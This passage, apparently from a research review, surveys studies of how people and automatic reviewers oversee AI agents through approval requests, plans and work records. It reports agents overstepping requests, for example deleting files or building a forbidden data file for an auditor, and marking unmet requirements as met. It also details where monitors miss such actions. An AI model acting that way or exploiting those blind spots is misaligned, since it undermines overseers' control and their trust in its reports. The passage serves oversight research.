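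The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, because a long run of harmless requests gives people a reason to expect another. Or the people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

The testers had little reason to protect files that weren't theirs. By the rule for when a request is worth reading, someone who loses nothing from a harmful action should spend no time looking for one, so a developer working on their own project might do better. Anthropic also published the experiment in support of a change to its product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped. That number matters because a reviewer that blocks everything catches every dangerous command. On real traffic inside the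 company, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

The automatic reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of these. We calculate from the published counts that using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

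### Showing more of the action and its history

Anthropic's experiment used one kind of request, while *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reader can spot the problem only if they know what the user forbade and how the agent made the file.

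| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, rearranged around the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The last version described the action's effect in words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this description to the recorded events but left the reader to judge whether the action broke the instructions.

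People with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, at least partly because they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from the pooled answers, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last version. Action details can therefore work as raw data, but people still made many mistakes with them. Even when the harm was visible in the action itself, they approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests with the last version and 10 of 40 with the log.

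The evidence that rearranging the facts helped is weaker. People approved unsafe requests about 8 percentage points less often with the last version than with the log, but the estimate ranges from 20 points less to 4 points more. They also answered about five seconds faster with the last version. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

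The value of reading the extra detail depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Compared with the short description, the last version took 17 seconds longer and raised the rate of needless refusals by about 6 percentage points. If one request in 200 is unsafe and a needless refusal takes two minutes to sort out, the last version adds an average of about 24 seconds per request. It would then prevent one unsafe approval in about 650 requests, so it would be worthwhile only if an unsafe action destroyed more than about 4.3 hours of work. If half the requests were unsafe, as in the study, it would be worthwhile if an unsafe action destroyed a little over two minutes of work. This calculation favors the last version, because it assumes that people stay just as alert when unsafe requests are rare.

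### Requests to people outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were "overreach", which went beyond what the user had requested. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

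One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. They took about eight seconds per request and approved 40% of the overreach. Some of these approvals may not be errors, because people may be happy with an action they didn't request. In this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. But 12 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

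A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had referred for human review. The model had already approved eight necessary actions, so seven of the ten remaining requests were overreach. Participants took longer over each request, about 12 seconds, yet they approved 46% of the overreach. This gives reason to doubt that people will judge requests well once an automatic reviewer has removed the routine ones. Participants may not have realized they had good reason to be suspicious, since nobody told them what share of the requests was overreach. Some may have assumed that the model had already vetted the actions.

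A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When requests arrived under those "ask" rules, they approved 67% of the overreach. Selection could explain some of this, since people who chose "never" didn't see requests in that category. But the group as a whole also let through more overreach than the people who decided on every action, 60% against 40%, although Yan assigned some later participants to this group without randomization. Perhaps people who had asked to be consulted felt that being consulted was protection enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

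### Approving a plan or each step

A plan lets people review many actions at once. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent based on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in current agents. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. The agent's plan was sound for three of them and flawed for the other three. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

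People without editing tools trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the sound ones. Depending on the task and group, 79–97% trusted a flawed plan and 81–97% trusted a sound one. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled participants.

The scoring overstates how gullible the participants were. The researchers asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result, and they counted "yes" as misplaced trust whenever the plan was imperfect. In the credit card task, the agent got the right result 78% of the time from an imperfect plan, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the agent never succeeded with the original plan and at least 80% of participants still trusted it. That plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Participants had to remember that rule from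 the tutorial to spot the problem.

Editing helped with the currency plan but made all three sound plans slightly worse on average. In the alarm-setting task, the success rate was 95% when people could neither edit the plan nor intervene in the steps, and 75% when they could only edit the plan. Reviewing can therefore do harm when the agent was already right, just as students did worse when they overruled a reliable light because of a blurry picture.

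Approving each step helped with mistakes that weren't in the plan. In the trip-planning task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people couldn't intervene, 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when they could approve or correct each step. Most people who saw the wrong choice evidently accepted it or failed to fix it, but someone who approved only the plan had no chance to catch it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this limit for high-level plans in general.

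### Checking a record of the agent's work

Many agents run from start to finish before the user inspects the result, an approach that *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calls the dominant strategy. By then the agent has already acted, but the user still has to find any mistakes in a large amount of information.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people oversee AI agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the report on that system, concludes that the system's tools for human involvement could improve results and reduce the burden of oversight.

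One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

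In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this version and four with the standard record. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Standard record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
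| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign made the search faster but didn't help people catch more errors. It also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. People could also do the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the two versions.

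The green check marks next to completed requirements may explain the extra confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. A summary based on that account is not an independent check, because it can repeat the mistake that the user is trying to find. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues was instead designed to have a separate monitor record what the agent actually did.

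People can also check actively and still miss the problem, like the students who opened every reading but followed the wrong diagnosis. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

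People who watch an agent live can miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Supervision still helped, mainly because participants stopped tasks as a precaution when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping the agent more readily prevents harm even if people don't identify the harmful action, but it also interrupts work that was going well.

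### When a cheaper check helps

Research on AI advice offers one explanation for these mixed results. Hossain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the idea that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system unless the explanations make its answers easier to check. People can check an answer with less effort when the explanation points them to decisive evidence instead of only giving them another reason to agree.

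This fits the rule for when a request is worth reading, but the later experiments suggest that a shorter search isn't enough by itself. With the redesigned record in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found errors faster but didn't find more of them. Designers need to measure detection separately from speed, because users may welcome a faster check that misses just as many errors.

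Only one exploratory study, in which half the requests were unsafe, gives direct evidence that details can help people check requests. The evidence that details can reassure users comes from people who trusted flawed plans and from the higher confidence in wrong answers. It is harder to judge whether users skip longer requests. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues spent more time on the longer requests, so they probably read at least some of the extra text. But they made only 12 decisions, and people may be more selective in everyday work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything in full.

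None of these experiments varied the amount of detail, the reading time and the share of harmful requests independently of one another. Hossain and colleagues varied the detail, which also changed the reading time, and kept the share of unsafe requests at one half. In Yan's study, the descriptions stayed the same, but the groups differed in the share of overreaching requests, the number of requests they saw and who had reviewed those requests first. People refused 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, where each session contained one, and 45–76% of unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The rarity of the dangerous commands may explain much of that gap, but the people, tasks and stakes also differed.

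### Design conclusions

The best-supported change to an approval request is to show the exact action with what the user originally asked for and any earlier steps that affect whether the action is acceptable. This information should come from a record the agent can't write to. The extra reading is hard to justify for routine requests, so it makes most sense for actions that could do serious harm. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a wrong summary, and they haven't yet tested whether readers would catch one.

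A common recommendation is to send people fewer approval requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. The fall in refusals over long sessions supports this advice. But Yan's second group saw fewer requests and still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions, so sending fewer requests isn't enough to make people judge the remaining ones well. A request could state why the action was flagged, although none of these experiments tested that.

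*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so that the user can judge them together. This may suit reversible file edits, but it is unsuitable for payments and permanent deletions, which need a decision beforehand. The trip-planning task is also a reason not to treat approval of a plan as approval of every later choice.

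Because people miss so much, it is safer to limit what a wrong approval can do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, which found that the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions in simulated attacks, runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Such blocking depends on a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing, the agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess.

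*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent had permission. Making a deletion reversible reduces the loss from approving it by mistake, so people don't need to read the request as carefully.

Automatic review cannot fully replace people either. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The average tester in Anthropic's own experiment was much less careful than the people this advice describes. An organisation that depends on careful reviewers could test them with planted commands, as Anthropic did, but it would also have to count how many harmless requests they refuse and measure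 how long they take.
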